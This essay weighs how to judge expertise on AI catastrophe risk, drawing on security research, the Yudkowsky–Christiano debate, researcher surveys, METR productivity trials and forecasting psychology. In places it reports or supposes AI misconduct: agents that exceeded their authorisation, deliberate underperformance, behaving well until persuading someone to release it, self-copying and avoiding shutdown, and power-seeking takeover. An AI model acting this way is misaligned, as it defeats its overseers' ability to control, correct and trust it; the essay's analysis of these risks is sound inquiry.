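In computer security, a critic who says a system is weak can prove it by breaking in. The critic's skill may be partly tacit, but the system's owner can see that the break-in worked without understanding how the critic came to suspect the weakness.

In machine learning, people can fool image classifiers, which are programs that identify what is in a picture, with specially altered pictures called adversarial examples. Researchers have proposed many defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and got past seven. The conference's reviewers had presumably found these defences convincing, so the attackers saw flaws that other specialists had missed.

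A critic who dismissed all nine defences without reading them would have been right about at least seven, so general suspicion is little evidence of skill. To show that they could tell good defences from bad ones, the critic would have had to predict which would survive the longest. People could test an alignment researcher the same way, by asking them to rank a set of safety methods before anyone attacks the methods.

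Failed attacks are harder to interpret than successful ones. If nobody breaks a defence, it may be sound, or nobody skilled enough may have tried. A critic who breaks a defence can therefore settle the argument in a way that a defender whose proposal survives cannot. This makes the public record look worse for defences than it would if proving them safe were as easy as proving them broken.

Critics and designers also disagree about which failures count. CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* discusses companies that sent email from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming replies would go nowhere. Someone registered the domain and received the replies, along with returned messages containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Thinking hard about the domain might have revealed the danger, but the companies could also have avoided it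 by using an address they controlled.

Yudkowsky argues that small anomalies deserve attention even if nobody can say how they would cause harm, because they show that someone's understanding of the system is wrong. In his view, a crash is a serious security problem even if no data is stolen. This is a good rule for designers, since fixing an oddity usually takes little effort, but a poor one for estimating probabilities, because most oddities never lead to anything serious. A researcher who treats every strange result from an AI system as a sign of disaster is using the design rule to estimate probabilities.

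Readers of the second dialogue suggested a test that needs no special talent, which is to build a sandboxed version of the system, sealed off from anything valuable, and pay people to break it. Another reader pointed out that such schemes already fail when the person in charge refuses to pay for flaws they consider unimportant. So people may still disagree about how much a flaw matters even after someone has found a working attack.

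### Whether the skill carries over to AI

People attack AI systems much as they attack other software, so security experience is clearly relevant to protecting AI from its users. It is less clear that this experience helps predict what an AI system will do when nobody is attacking it. That depends on whether AI failures will be, in Cahalan's terms, more like lightning strikes or burglaries.

Yudkowsky argues that alignment failures will resemble burglaries, even if the AI is not hostile. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral says that the important thing is "the optimization part", not the adversary, because a process that searches hard for a particular result will find routes to it that its designers never considered. Schneier makes a similar point in *Bruce Schneier: We Are Asking the Wrong Cybersecurity Questions* (2021), an interview on his blog. He describes the tax code as a set of algorithms with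 loopholes that accountants exploit, and says that AI systems will find such hacks too, perhaps without realising that they are hacks.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope disagreed in 2023, in a long reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. He argued that a trained network is not an adversary by default, and that habits from computer security therefore mislead people about alignment. A burglar already wants to break in, whereas training shapes what an AI system wants. Pope added that a security mindset would be a terrible way to bring up children with good values. The comparison has limits, since parents start with a human child, but it does show that Yudkowsky's argument depends on the assumption that training will leave the system with aims that conflict with its developers' aims.

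Yudkowsky and Pope are closer than they seem about what developers should do. Yudkowsky says developers should make sure an AI never searches for ways to hurt people, rather than build one that does and then try to contain it. He and Pope disagree about how likely ordinary training is to produce such a search, and skill at breaking into computers doesn't settle that.

By 2026 both sides had more evidence. The agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that exceeded their authorisation found routes their developers had not blocked, much as Schneier and Yudkowsky had predicted. People were right to look for holes in the restrictions on those agents. But the agents that broke into other organisations' systems did so while taking security tests, in which attacking computers was already part of the task, so the break-ins do not show that ordinary training makes systems hostile to their developers. The incidents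 therefore support using security methods to check the limits on AI agents more strongly than they support Yudkowsky's view of the goals of future systems.

Security experience can also lead people to overestimate how often weaknesses cause disaster. A reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy commented on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* that thieves probably already have most people's credit card details, yet fraud makes up only a small fraction of banks' costs. If weaknesses led to disaster as often as security experts seem to expect, the financial system would be about to collapse. Another reader answered that small holes might unexpectedly grow. A pessimist about AI could add that banks survive because they can refund customers and try again, which nobody could do after an extinction. That is a reason to take flaws in AI safety plans more seriously than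 flaws in banking, because the harm would be greater, but it doesn't make the harm more probable.

### From "this plan has a flaw" to a probability

A critic who says a plan has a flaw can often prove it by breaking the plan or by naming a false assumption that it depends on, though the designers may be able to fix the flaw. The claim that every plan will fail is much harder to check because it covers plans that nobody has thought of yet.

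A critic can't get from one claim to the other just by finding more flaws. Suppose each plan for aligning AI has a 7 in 9 chance of failing, the same rate as the image defences. If there are ten plans and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is (7/9)¹⁰, or about 8%. If all ten depend on one assumption and fail only when it is false, they fail together, and the chance is 78%. Likewise, a single way to read the disk defeated all seven hidden keys.

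Yudkowsky thinks alignment proposals share a problem because he believes the planning ability that makes an AI useful also makes it dangerous. That belief comes from his theory of intelligence. His security mindset may help him spot where a proposal assumes otherwise, but it can't show that the theory is true.

Even if there were a 78% chance that every plan fails, the chance of catastrophe would be lower, because people might notice the failures in time and decide not to build the most dangerous systems, or they might be able to recover from the failures.

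The second dialogue does give odds, for a fictional company that wants to build trading drones without worrying about security. Coral puts the odds against its success at a million to one and says that good advice might improve them fivefold, to a still almost hopeless 200,000 to one. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%. How much a safety measure helps therefore depends heavily on the starting odds, and Coral bases hers on a quick judgment of the company's leader, whom she has never met.

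## Rival claims of expertise from machine-learning practitioners and alignment theorists

Alignment theorists who claim a security mindset often encounter machine-learning practitioners who claim a different skill, a feel for how AI systems behave that comes mainly from building and training them. The practitioners say that theorists, who reason mainly from general arguments about intelligent agents, lack this feel. Theorists reply that experience with today's systems is a poor guide to far more capable ones. Most listeners can't check either claim directly, so they have to decide which group to trust, and on which questions.

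### What each side claims to see

In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared the two ways of thinking, which he called the Engineering and Philosophy approaches. According to the definitions that Field (2025) quotes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Engineering is "empirically driven" and looks at problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to get worse. Philosophy thinks more about "the limit of very advanced systems" and takes thought experiments seriously even if they seem implausible with current technology. Steinhardt wrote in *More Is Different for AI* that committed engineers tend to find Philosophy "fundamentally confused and ungrounded", while committed philosophers think most Engineering work is irrelevant to long-term safety at best.

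Christiano made much of the practitioners' case in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin". He expected people to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". He also argued that training would prevent some of the behavior Yudkowsky feared, such as an AI hiding its abilities until it can take over. Training adjusts a system in many small steps toward whatever scores better, so if developers keep rewarding impressive work, versions that deliberately hold back will lose out to versions that don't.

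An alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's reply, and who mostly favored theory, answered that this depends on how developers train the system. If they train it on a subject with plenty of data and then use it on one with very little, it could fail on purpose at the second, because training had never penalised it for doing so. An AI might also behave well until one critical moment, such as persuading someone to release it, after which it would be too late to correct it. Practitioners are better placed to judge how often developers train systems on one subject and use them on another. But they can't learn much from experience about a critical moment that has never occurred.

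Yudkowsky said in a comment on the review that nobody can solve alignment by "twiddling systems weak enough to be passively safe" and hoping that their behavior carries over to dangerous ones. Christiano disagreed, partly because he expected AI to improve gradually. If it does, developers will have systems similar to the first dangerous ones for long enough to learn from them, so their experience will stay relevant. That experience may stop being relevant just when people need it if AI improves in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky expected. A practitioner's feel for today's systems can't settle which of them is right.

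Both men's positions also depend on how a trained system generalises to situations that differ from its training. Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot about this in advance but that "right now" they "just mostly don't know". That is a reason for practitioners as well as theorists to distrust a confident feeling about how systems with much greater capabilities will turn out.

The reviewer thought this ignorance should increase people's worry. If engineers overlook something important about a rocket, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel than expected. But the comparison assumes that a good outcome from AI is as narrow a target as a successful launch, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Christiano compared training to animal breeding instead, and guessed that people carefully bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly even as their abilities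 grew well beyond those of humans today. The reviewer replied that friendly humans already exist, but nobody has seen a superhuman AI with the right aims.

A reader of Steinhardt's related post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* complained that all his evidence for sudden changes in AI systems came from experiments, and asked whether the philosophical approach had ever predicted anything better. Steinhardt answered that each approach had strengths and limits. He thought most people in machine learning would rely 95% on empirical evidence and 5% on philosophy, and recommended something closer to 50/50. That split was also a judgment, and although it is sensible advice for a field that had neglected one approach, it doesn't answer the reader's question about which has the better record.

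### Practitioners who are alarmed

Many safety researchers in industry think the danger of AI catastrophe is serious, so the division between confident practitioners and worried theorists is too simple. The reviewer of Christiano's reply jokingly called the two sides "Prosers" and "Poets" and counted most safety researchers in industry as Prosers, who trust experiments more than Poets do and are usually more optimistic. Christiano, the reviewer's main example of a Proser, still thinks the danger is serious.

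Yudkowsky, the main example of a Poet, rejected the label. He said he doesn't expect theory on paper to work either, and that people should stop and find ways to increase human intelligence before going further.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) repeats estimates from a campaign group's list that puts LeCun at 0% and Hinton and Christiano at about 50%. The list is a rough guide, since Hinton gave 10–20% only a month after the paper appeared. But Hinton and LeCun, who both helped invent the methods practitioners use, still disagree widely. By September 2026, some of the strongest public warnings came from people such as Hubinger and Coxon, who had worked at one of the companies building the most capable systems. Anyone who rejects a high p(doom) because "people who actually build AI aren't worried" is therefore mistaken about what those people think.

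### What surveys add

Field reports that AI Impacts, a research group, had earlier surveyed thousands of machine-learning authors, and that roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Most of them were presumably not alignment theorists, so worry extends well beyond the theorists.

For his own survey, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), none of which required an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

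| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
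| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups disagreed most about whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI and whether the risks are exaggerated. They disagreed much less about whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers were also more confident than the others that existing methods can produce AGI, so some of the disagreement is about how far those methods will go. Many people who doubt the danger may simply doubt that such capable systems are coming.

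These averages are rough. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, and their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Field collected the answers before the large advances in AI in 2025, so views on existing methods may have changed.

Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. He found that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. His abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of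 the rest.

Field suggests that some sceptics may doubt the danger because they don't know the arguments, rather than because they have rejected them. However, people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about alignment. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

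Field also had each person read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and one was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the change could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence against ignorance as the main explanation, since the reading took only a few minutes.

Safety researchers, in turn, knew less about some of the harder ideas in machine learning. The survey measured knowledge of terms, but not whether respondents had a feel for either subject.

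### A test of practitioners' feel

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested one kind of practical feel directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result and offered to pay them more for more accurate predictions.

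| Who made the estimate | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% shorter |
| The programmers, in advance | 24% shorter |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had actually made them slower. The confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% more time, but it excludes any time saving. The machine-learning experts' estimates were even less accurate than the programmers'.

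The programmers were good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their predictions correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Like the students who predicted their thesis dates, they could rank cases but misjudged something more basic, in their case how AI affected their speed. One likely reason is that a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it, so even years of practice may teach them little about the difference. Some programmers also said the work took less effort with AI, and they may have mistaken ease for speed.

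Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from their results. The programmers knew their large, complex projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. Some of them also said the AI did not use important tacit knowledge about their projects. The tools dated from early 2025, and better ones soon replaced them.

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning programmers and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR called the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR thought AI was probably speeding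 programmers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, so their feeling that AI makes them faster may have become correct.

They may still overestimate the effect. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could examine work by two of them and was confident both were exaggerating.

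Programmers may also miss problems that AI creates for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes monitoring data on 22,000 developers. Individual gains had lasted until May 2026, but the time colleagues spent checking code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster.

The METR trial is good evidence that people can use a technology every day and still be wrong about whether it helps them. It is much weaker evidence about AI risk, because estimating your own speed is a different task from judging whether a training method will produce a dangerous system. The trial also does not show that practitioners always overrate AI, and in the forecasting tournament, AI experts underestimated how fast AI would improve.

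A similar test would ask theorists to predict, before a training run, whether the model would show a particular behavior, such as hiding an ability. Practitioners could make the same predictions, and a third group could run the experiment. The public evidence on Yudkowsky's judgment is much less controlled, consisting largely of a bet about one mathematics contest and a list of predictions that a critic selected. The METR trial should therefore not count in the theorists' favor, because it exposed practitioners' errors partly by virtue of their having made predictions that someone could measure.

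### Goldman's evidence for choosing between experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He suggests looking at their arguments, their track records, their interests and biases, how many other experts agree with them, and what other experts think of their competence.

A novice often can't check an expert's premises, so Goldman suggests watching how the experts respond to each other. If one keeps answering objections and the other never does, the first probably knows more, though a quick and polished answer may only show practice in debating. Neither side clearly wins by this test, because Christiano complained that Yudkowsky had not engaged with the most promising plans for alignment, and the reviewer complained that Christiano had not answered the argument about the rocket.

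A novice can sometimes notice when an expert is answering a weaker argument than the one theorists make. One of Field's respondents said the top misconception about AI risk was that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies", but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require AI to be conscious. Theorists could make the same mistake by assuming every practitioner thinks AI is harmless.

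This test is hard to pass for anyone with tacit grounds, because "You would understand if you had trained these models" and "you would understand if you had done the exercises" give an opponent nothing to answer.

Goldman shows that ten experts who agree may be no better evidence than one. Suppose one expert's alarm raises a listener's credence in catastrophe from 10% to about 18%. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently should raise it to about 31%. If the second expert only repeats the first one's opinion, the listener's credence should stay at 18%.

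A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first expert's opinion is true. This holds even if they adopt that opinion only 40% of the time. Alignment theorists who learned from the same few writers may therefore add little evidence to one another's warnings. The same goes for practitioners who dismiss the danger because everyone in their laboratory does.

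Agreement between practitioners and theorists is more informative than agreement within either group. Hinton spent decades working on neural networks and Yudkowsky started from theory, so their shared concern is better evidence than agreement between two colleagues at MIRI. Their views are not fully independent, because each can read what the other side writes.

**Appraisals and credentials.** Goldman treats degrees and professional recognition as a kind of agreement, because the people who award them are satisfied that the expert has mastered what they think is important. Practitioners have far more of these than alignment theorists do, but a doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can do research in machine learning. Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison with software, where a developer is not necessarily a security expert. Yampolskiy is not neutral, but he is right that credentials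 in one field don't automatically carry over to another. Similarly, a theorist's reputation among other theorists may only show that they share the same views. Hinton and LeCun both have outstanding credentials, so a novice can't use credentials to decide which of them to believe.

Practitioners and theorists can both have money or careers at stake. As evidence that such interests can bias research, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that everyone in a field shares is harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts they might consult have it too.

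Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people in 2001 could have said whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can tell that they have expertise without acquiring that expertise.

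Goldman adds that a right answer is more impressive if there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is less likely. A theorist who predicted in detail how an AI agent would get around a particular restriction would deserve more credit than one who predicted only that something would go wrong. Likewise, a practitioner who says better training will remove a worry should specify which method will do so and by when.

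Track records can't yet show which group is right about far more capable systems, because nobody has observed one.

Some philosophers doubt that Goldman's approach can succeed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* notes that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, and doubts that judging the experts' reliability will dependably give them a better justified view. In the dispute over AI, however, a novice can trust different groups on different questions. Practitioners deserve more trust on how developers train current systems and how those systems usually fail. Theorists may have noticed assumptions that practitioners make without realising it, for example that a system which behaves well under supervision will also behave well without it.

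## Whether asking for reasons makes a judgment better or worse

People who trust a forecaster usually still want to hear the forecaster's reasons. Some forecasters resist because they think putting an intuition into words spoils it. Psychologists have found cases where this happens, and others where people judge better after writing their reasons down.

### Where explaining does harm

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students to rate strawberry jams that experts had also rated. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than did students who just tasted and rated. The correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for the students who just tasted and about 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons, according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*.

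JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* gives the usual explanation, that looking for reasons drew the students' attention to features that stood out but didn't matter. For instance, a student might mention that a jam is lumpy because lumpiness is easy to name, and then rate the jam lower for it.

In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups chose courses that matched expert opinion less closely than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler thought that analysing reasons made people rely on poor criteria, while evaluating every attribute made the options seem more alike.

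A commenter on LessWrong's *Thinking Too Much* objected that the experts may also have judged without introspecting, in which case students who introspected would be expected to disagree with them. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by using people's own later opinions instead. Students who thought about their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it three weeks later.

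Describing a face can also make it harder to recognise. In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a simulated bank robbery. Participants who then described the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up than participants who listed American states and capitals instead. *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) describes repeats of the experiment by many laboratories. Describing the robber immediately after the video made participants only 4% less likely to choose him, but describing him 20 minutes later made them 16% less likely. The effect is real, but depends heavily on timing and was smaller than in the original experiment.

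Tasting jam and recognising a robber have little in common with forecasting, so studies of basketball predictions are more relevant. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) asked people who considered themselves basketball experts to predict games in the last 16 of the American college tournament. Those who analysed their reasons before predicting picked fewer winners than those who did not. Two years later, another team found that people who knew more about basketball predicted worse than people who knew less, because they relied on their specific knowledge and neglected the teams' past performance. Adams, who writes about predicting the tournament, suspects that office betting pools reward knowledge of statistics more than knowledge of basketball.

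Listing reasons may have had a similar effect on Halberstadt and Levine's experts. They could easily write down that a star player was injured or that one team defended well, and after doing so they may have given less weight to the teams' records. If so, asking for reasons would have encouraged the inside view that Kahneman and Tversky warned about.

Some psychologists went further and claimed that people make better complex decisions if they don't deliberate at all. In the typical experiment, people read about several cars or apartments and then chose the best one, either after thinking it over or after a distracting task. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, ran a large replication and a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, and found no reliable support for the claim that distraction leads to better choices. Attempts to show the same effect in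 medical diagnosis have also given inconsistent results, according to *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015). A forecaster can cite the jam study as a reason not to explain a judgment, but has little evidence that thinking less about a complicated question produces better answers.

### Where explaining helps

People are often overconfident in their answers to factual questions. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether this is because people neglect evidence against the answer they choose. They asked two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right, first without writing reasons and then with them.

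In the first experiment, 68 people listed every reason they could think of for and against both answers before choosing. In the second, 189 people chose an answer and then wrote one or two reasons. The table shows how far their average stated probability exceeded the share of questions they got right, in percentage points.

| What people wrote | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence with reasons |
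|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| One reason for their answer | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason against their answer | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason for and one against | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Koriat and colleagues found that having people write a reason for their answer had no effect on their calibration, presumably because people already think of such reasons without prompting. Writing a reason against the answer significantly improved calibration, but writing one of each did not. When people wrote both, the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason for. The researchers tried again with 44 people who wrote the reasons before choosing an answer, but that didn't improve calibration either.

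Some people found it hard to give reasons against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues asked 66 people for such a reason and had to exclude 11 of them, who wrote mostly or only reasons for their answer. In the first experiment, people's confidence correlated with the strength of their main reason for the chosen answer (0.66) but not with the strength of their main reason against it.

A forecaster who can give ten arguments for a catastrophe and none against may be more overconfident than one who gives no arguments. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave people a case study in four parts and asked them questions about it after each part. They grew more confident as they read, but not significantly more accurate. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

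People leave out reasons against their judgments, and *Known Unknowns* (2015) argues that they also neglect what they don't know. It argues that asking people to list these unknowns reduces overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative. For AI catastrophe, the list would be long and might include how the first highly capable systems will work and which governments will control them.

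### Who is asking, and what they reward

People think differently when they have to justify themselves to someone. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability almost always affects how people make decisions, but not always for the better, because they sometimes just conform to their audience's views. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and when their audience:

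- has views they don't know
- cares about accuracy
- cares about how they reasoned more than about a particular result
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask

People who defend a p(doom) in public rarely meet these conditions. They usually formed their opinion long ago, and they know what their readers think. Someone writing for other alignment researchers, or for an AI company's investors, can easily guess which number those readers will like. Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found that accountability generally didn't help on tasks that were politically charged or involved a lot of randomness, and sometimes made people's judgments worse. Forecasting AI catastrophe is probably both kinds of task.

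*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in the tournament that produced the superforecasters. For ten months, 1,850 people forecast up to 137 world events and could write justifications. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy alone, on reasoning alone, or equally on both. Good reasoning meant following good forecasting practice and writing justifications that other forecasters found useful. The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast, halved to match the scale from 0 to 1, and how often a justification led a reader to change their own forecast.

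| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.139 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.149 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The people held accountable for their reasoning forecast worst as a group, and their disadvantage grew during the season, though the difference between individual forecasters was much smaller. But they wrote the most persuasive justifications. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because people who must defend their thinking try harder to turn tacit knowledge into something others can follow.

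Readers who changed their forecasts after seeing a justification became more accurate 85% of the time, so the justifications contained useful information. But these readers gained no more when the writer was held accountable for reasoning than when the writer was held accountable for accuracy. Chang and colleagues warned that people may misjudge how much they learn from one another's explanations. This matters especially for AI catastrophe, because nobody can reward a forecaster in time for being right about it. Listeners can judge only the reasoning, so they may come to favor good explainers over good forecasters.

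Accurate forecasters tend to write different reasons from inaccurate ones. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to analyse the reasons people gave for 69,263 forecasts over four years of the same tournament. More accurate forecasters referred more often to how similar cases had turned out (a correlation of 0.32) and did more to weigh conflicting views (0.28). In one of their examples, about whether North Korea would launch a missile, noting when it last launched one counts as using a comparison, but speculating about what its leader does when he feels ignored does not.

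These correlations are modest. The use of comparisons accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy, and it may be more a sign of skill than a cause of it. In the fourth year, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had considered similar cases. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the software's rating of what they wrote. So reading forecasters' reasons is a better way to judge their accuracy than asking whether they considered similar cases.

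The reasons were also short, averaging 73 words in a later tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* explains that tournaments ask too many questions for anyone to spend ten hours on each. The research therefore shows little about the long arguments people make for and against AI catastrophe.

### Where a forecast of AI catastrophe belongs

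Asking for reasons did most harm when people were judging a taste or a face. They perceived many features at once, and the few they could name were poor guides. Asking helped most with general-knowledge questions, where people had to remember facts and decide how strongly each one supported an answer. The basketball study doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since predicting a game also means combining facts. The effect may depend on whether the reasons that come to mind first are the important ones.

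A forecast of AI catastrophe is much more like a general-knowledge question than a jam tasting. It depends on how fast AI will improve, how hard alignment is and what governments will do. Most people learned what they know about these things by reading or hearing it, and knowledge acquired in words is usually easier to put into words than the taste of a jam or the look of a face.

The researchers could also show that people's intuitions were good before they had to explain them. Students who only tasted the jam largely agreed with the experts, and people who hadn't described the robber were better at identifying him. A forecaster who says that explaining a 60% estimate would spoil it is assuming the estimate was good to begin with, which nobody has shown.

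The jam study still suggests a way that explaining a p(doom) could make it worse. A researcher who is asked why they are worried may mention an incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems, because it is dramatic and easy to describe. Their worry may have come from dozens of small results that are hard to summarise. If they then adjust their number to fit the incident, they may replace a better judgment with a worse one. An optimist could make the same mistake by pointing to one reassuring test.

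Some judgments about AI, such as an engineer's sense that a training run is about to fail, are closer to perception than to reasoning. It makes sense to write down the engineer's verdict before asking for an explanation.

### When worried and sceptical forecasters explained themselves

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to see what would happen when they exchanged reasons at length. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds.

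Neither group moved much toward the other. At the end, the concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would discover that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

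The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So the sceptics thought AI could do harm, but mainly doubted that a catastrophe would come this century.

In the study, two groups heard each other's reasons in detail and still gave probabilities that differed by a factor of more than 160. Some participants may have had grounds they couldn't convey. Or the groups may have started from different assumptions about how quickly the world changes, with neither having more evidence for its assumptions than the other. The continued disagreement doesn't show which explanation is right, and the study had only 22 participants, so a different group might have changed their estimates more. But the result suggests that a listener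 shouldn't expect a full exchange of reasons to produce a number that everyone accepts.

### Recording the number first

A forecaster can get most of the benefit of giving reasons without losing the original intuition by writing the intuition down first:

1. Before discussing the question or looking at other people's estimates, write down a probability and a range, along with the event and the deadline.
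2. List every reason you can think of on both sides, starting with the reasons against your own number. Then list what you would most like to know but don't.
3. Leave the first number as it is and write down a second one.
4. Compare the two, and try to say which item on the list accounts for the difference.

The second step asks for every reason because Koriat and colleagues found that giving one reason on each side made little difference. A listener guiding someone through these steps should ask for accuracy and withhold their own estimate until the end, so that the forecaster can't aim to please them.

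Suppose a forecaster first puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 60%, then lists their reasons and revises it to 35%. If they can explain the change, for example by saying they hadn't considered that governments might stop a dangerous project, the second number is probably better. If 60% still feels right and nothing on the list explains why, something may be missing from the list. They could look for it by asking which experiment or event would make the feeling go away. If they find nothing, they should report both numbers.

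If someone gives the same probability after listing their reasons as before, this is only weak support for it, because people can find reasons to fit a number they have already chosen. A large change should be rare if listing reasons only corrects ordinary overconfidence. In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, listing all the reasons lowered people's average stated probability from 72% to about 70%.

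The forecaster can find out which of their numbers to trust by following the same steps for fifty questions about AI that will be settled within a year. If the second numbers get better Brier scores, the forecaster should usually rely on those, and a listener should be wary of a p(doom) that never went through the same process. If the first numbers do better, the forecaster has evidence that explaining makes their judgments about AI worse, and can show it to a listener who asks why they prefer not to explain.

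## Overall estimates compared with estimates built from separate premises

Forecasters can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe directly, or they can split the prediction into separate claims, give each claim a probability and combine the results. The two estimates are often far apart, which leaves forecasters unsure which to believe.

### Carlsmith's calculation

The best-known estimate built from separate premises is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Carlsmith, a philosopher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He had in mind systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

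The table gives his six premises. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true. The last two columns show the effect of raising or lowering every probability by ten percentage points, with the last premise capped at 100%.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
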